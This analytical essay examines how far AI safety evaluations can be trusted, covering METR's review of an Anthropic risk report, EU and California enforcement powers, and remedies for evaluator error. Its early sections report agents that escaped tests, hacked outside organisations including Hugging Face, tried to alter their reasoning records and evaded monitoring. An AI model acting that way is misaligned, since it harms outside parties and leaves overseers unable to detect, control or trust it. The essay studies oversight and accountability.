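People may also distrust a result because of who reported it. AI companies want to sell their models, so they have a reason to make them look safe. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a briefing in which Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that companies often run their most capable models internally without the usual safeguards, and that published evaluations may not represent how the models are used.

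There is also evidence of companies reporting against their own interest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its biological weapons filters hadn't covered its human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had used those platforms, in around 133 million exchanges. In the same risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A company concerned only with looking safe would have had little reason to publish either, unless it expected someone else to find out.

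Some critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful or to get regulation that hurts smaller rivals. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" for regulatory advantage. Anthropic denied it, and the claim about its motive remains an allegation. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic argued that the model was less dangerous than officials believed, which doesn't fit the accusation well.

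Researchers may gain attention from alarming results. Some jailbreak papers reported success rates near 100% that Souly and colleagues couldn't reproduce. This shows that published results can lean towards alarm, but the cause could be either that dramatic numbers are easier to publish or that honest researchers used poor graders.

Both sceptics and pessimists could cite the incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke out of tests and hacked outside organisations. In *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, Albergotti (2026) takes a fairly relaxed view of OpenAI's slowdown. He thinks safety is part of the product, so OpenAI has to fix unreliable agents to survive as a business, and he doubts that humanity will be "wildly caught off guard".

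Chan and his colleague Sam Manning were more worried. Manning said the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable". OpenAI's own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing.

Albergotti is probably right that commercial pressure pushes companies to fix failures that customers notice. But we can't tell from the known incidents how many others went undetected, and the monitoring failure supports Chan's concern. Some capability tests require running models without safeguards, so doing so isn't always reckless, but evaluators then need much better containment.

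### What METR could check

METR's review of one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows how far an outside evaluator can correct a company. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

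METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists the non-public material that Anthropic supplied. This included an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster AI research, the survey questions, and details of how the company followed up with participants. METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review, but it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

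METR objected to the survey for several reasons. The lowest probability staff could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought there was a 40% chance would have given the same answer as someone who thought there was none. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level. One table covered capabilities "we don't expect to see". Because of its own trials, METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

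Five of the 16 had initially chosen an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic asked those five what they meant, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them. However, following up only with people who gave worrying answers can correct false alarms but not misses. Asking some of the other eleven to explain their answers would have checked for misses too.

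METR also thought the argument had a gap. A model that can't fully automate research might still speed up AI progress dramatically by running experiments while people choose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use, which had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating research in any key field. So Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its report didn't provide enough evidence for it.

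METR wrote two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. The second dropped two complaints:

| Complaint in the original review | Severity | Expected correction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic wrote that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but one had never directly answered the question | Significant | Say that one person didn't answer directly |
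| The report left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools | Minor | Add the word |

The criticisms of the survey's design stayed because rewording the report couldn't fix them. METR recommends reading the original review, a sensible safeguard against making a company's first version look better than it was. METR had used the same two-version approach for its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

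Anthropic could veto publication of METR's entire review or redact sensitive information from it. It made no redactions, and METR published serious criticism, so there is no sign that METR's dependence on Anthropic for access softened this review. But outsiders can't judge a review that a company has blocked. Anthropic let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed a veto. METR wants to limit such control to redactions in future.

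METR had better terms for its separate *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

### What can a regulator do with an uncertain result?

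Regulators can demand evidence that an invited reviewer can only request. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require documents from developers of general-purpose models. If these aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a developer to reduce a risk when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", which doesn't require proof that the model is dangerous. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The Act doesn't specify how probable the danger must be before the Commission can act.

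The Commission is now using the first of these powers. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen said requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

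Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent the requests and was assessing the replies. It has still made no finding against OpenAI or Anthropic. If it finds a violation, it can fine the company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

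The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear which of these covers an agent that escapes from a closed test. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such failures.

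A developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it imposes a fine, and can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A court case can take years and doesn't normally suspend the decision, although judges can grant temporary relief. If the Commission restricted a safe model by mistake, the developer might win in court only after the model was obsolete. The chance to respond early is therefore probably more useful against a false alarm than a court challenge.

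California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure and gives the state no general power to block a release. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. As worded, the ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so honest mistakes in either direction are mostly safe from penalties.

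Informal pressure can leave a developer with less recourse than a formal order. The US government's restriction on GPT-5.6 was officially voluntary, so OpenAI had no clear decision to appeal.

### Which remedies are already in use?

| Remedy | Already in use | Only a proposal so far |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing error rates | Some filters and graders | Capability tests in general |
| Issuing corrections | Changelogs, retractions and METR's paired reviews | Equal prominence in both directions |
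| Keeping transcripts for regrading | Some research projects | A general duty to keep them and give outsiders access |
| Scoring past judgements | Weather warnings and some AI forecasts | Routine scoring of companies' warnings and clearances |

Error rates are much easier to publish for graders than for capability tests, because human labellers can check graders. Publishing them may also do little by itself for public trust. The National Weather Service reports its false-alarm ratio, but when Trainor and colleagues wrote, it had no official way to tell the public that a particular warning had been false.

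Giving a probability with each warning may help more. It improved both compliance and decisions in LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, which reports another experiment, found that combining a probability with a recommendation gave most of the benefit of each. An evaluator could say "we think there's a 20% chance that this model is over the threshold, and recommend restricting it". If the model later proved safe, this would look less like a mistake than a flat claim of danger would. METR made the related suggestion that Anthropic's survey let staff choose "<1%" or enter any percentage.

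Corrections already appear in both directions, but people may not notice them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 opens with a dated changelog, which includes corrections such as a benchmark score changed from 70.7% to 70.6%. That is good practice for small errors, but if a headline result is wrong, a line in a changelog won't reach most of the people who saw the original announcement. To be equally prominent, the correction would have to be announced in the same places, whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

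Saved transcripts let other people find grading errors, as Failure First's regrading of its own results showed. Some transcripts contain dangerous instructions, so companies would have to let only trusted reviewers see them. The Hugging Face attack suggests that evaluators also need to keep a copy of agents' reasoning records where the agents can't reach it, in case they try to alter the originals.

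Later scoring is harder because dangerous models may be rare. Suppose that one of ten models turns out to be dangerous. One evaluator had given each model a 10% chance of being dangerous, and another had given each a 1% chance. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a dangerous model and 0 for a safe one. Lower is better. The first evaluator scores 0.090 and the second 0.098, so the measure hardly penalises the second for being far too confident. A logarithmic score, which averages −ln(probability given to what happened), separates them more clearly, at 0.33 and 0.47. With only ten models, luck could still explain much of the difference.

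To score evaluators, someone also has to establish the outcomes, which takes far longer for biology than for hacking, as the cases of Claude Opus 4 and Astra showed. If scorers counted only settled cases, they would mostly grade judgements about hacking, and an evaluator could earn a good record without anyone knowing how well it judges biological risk.
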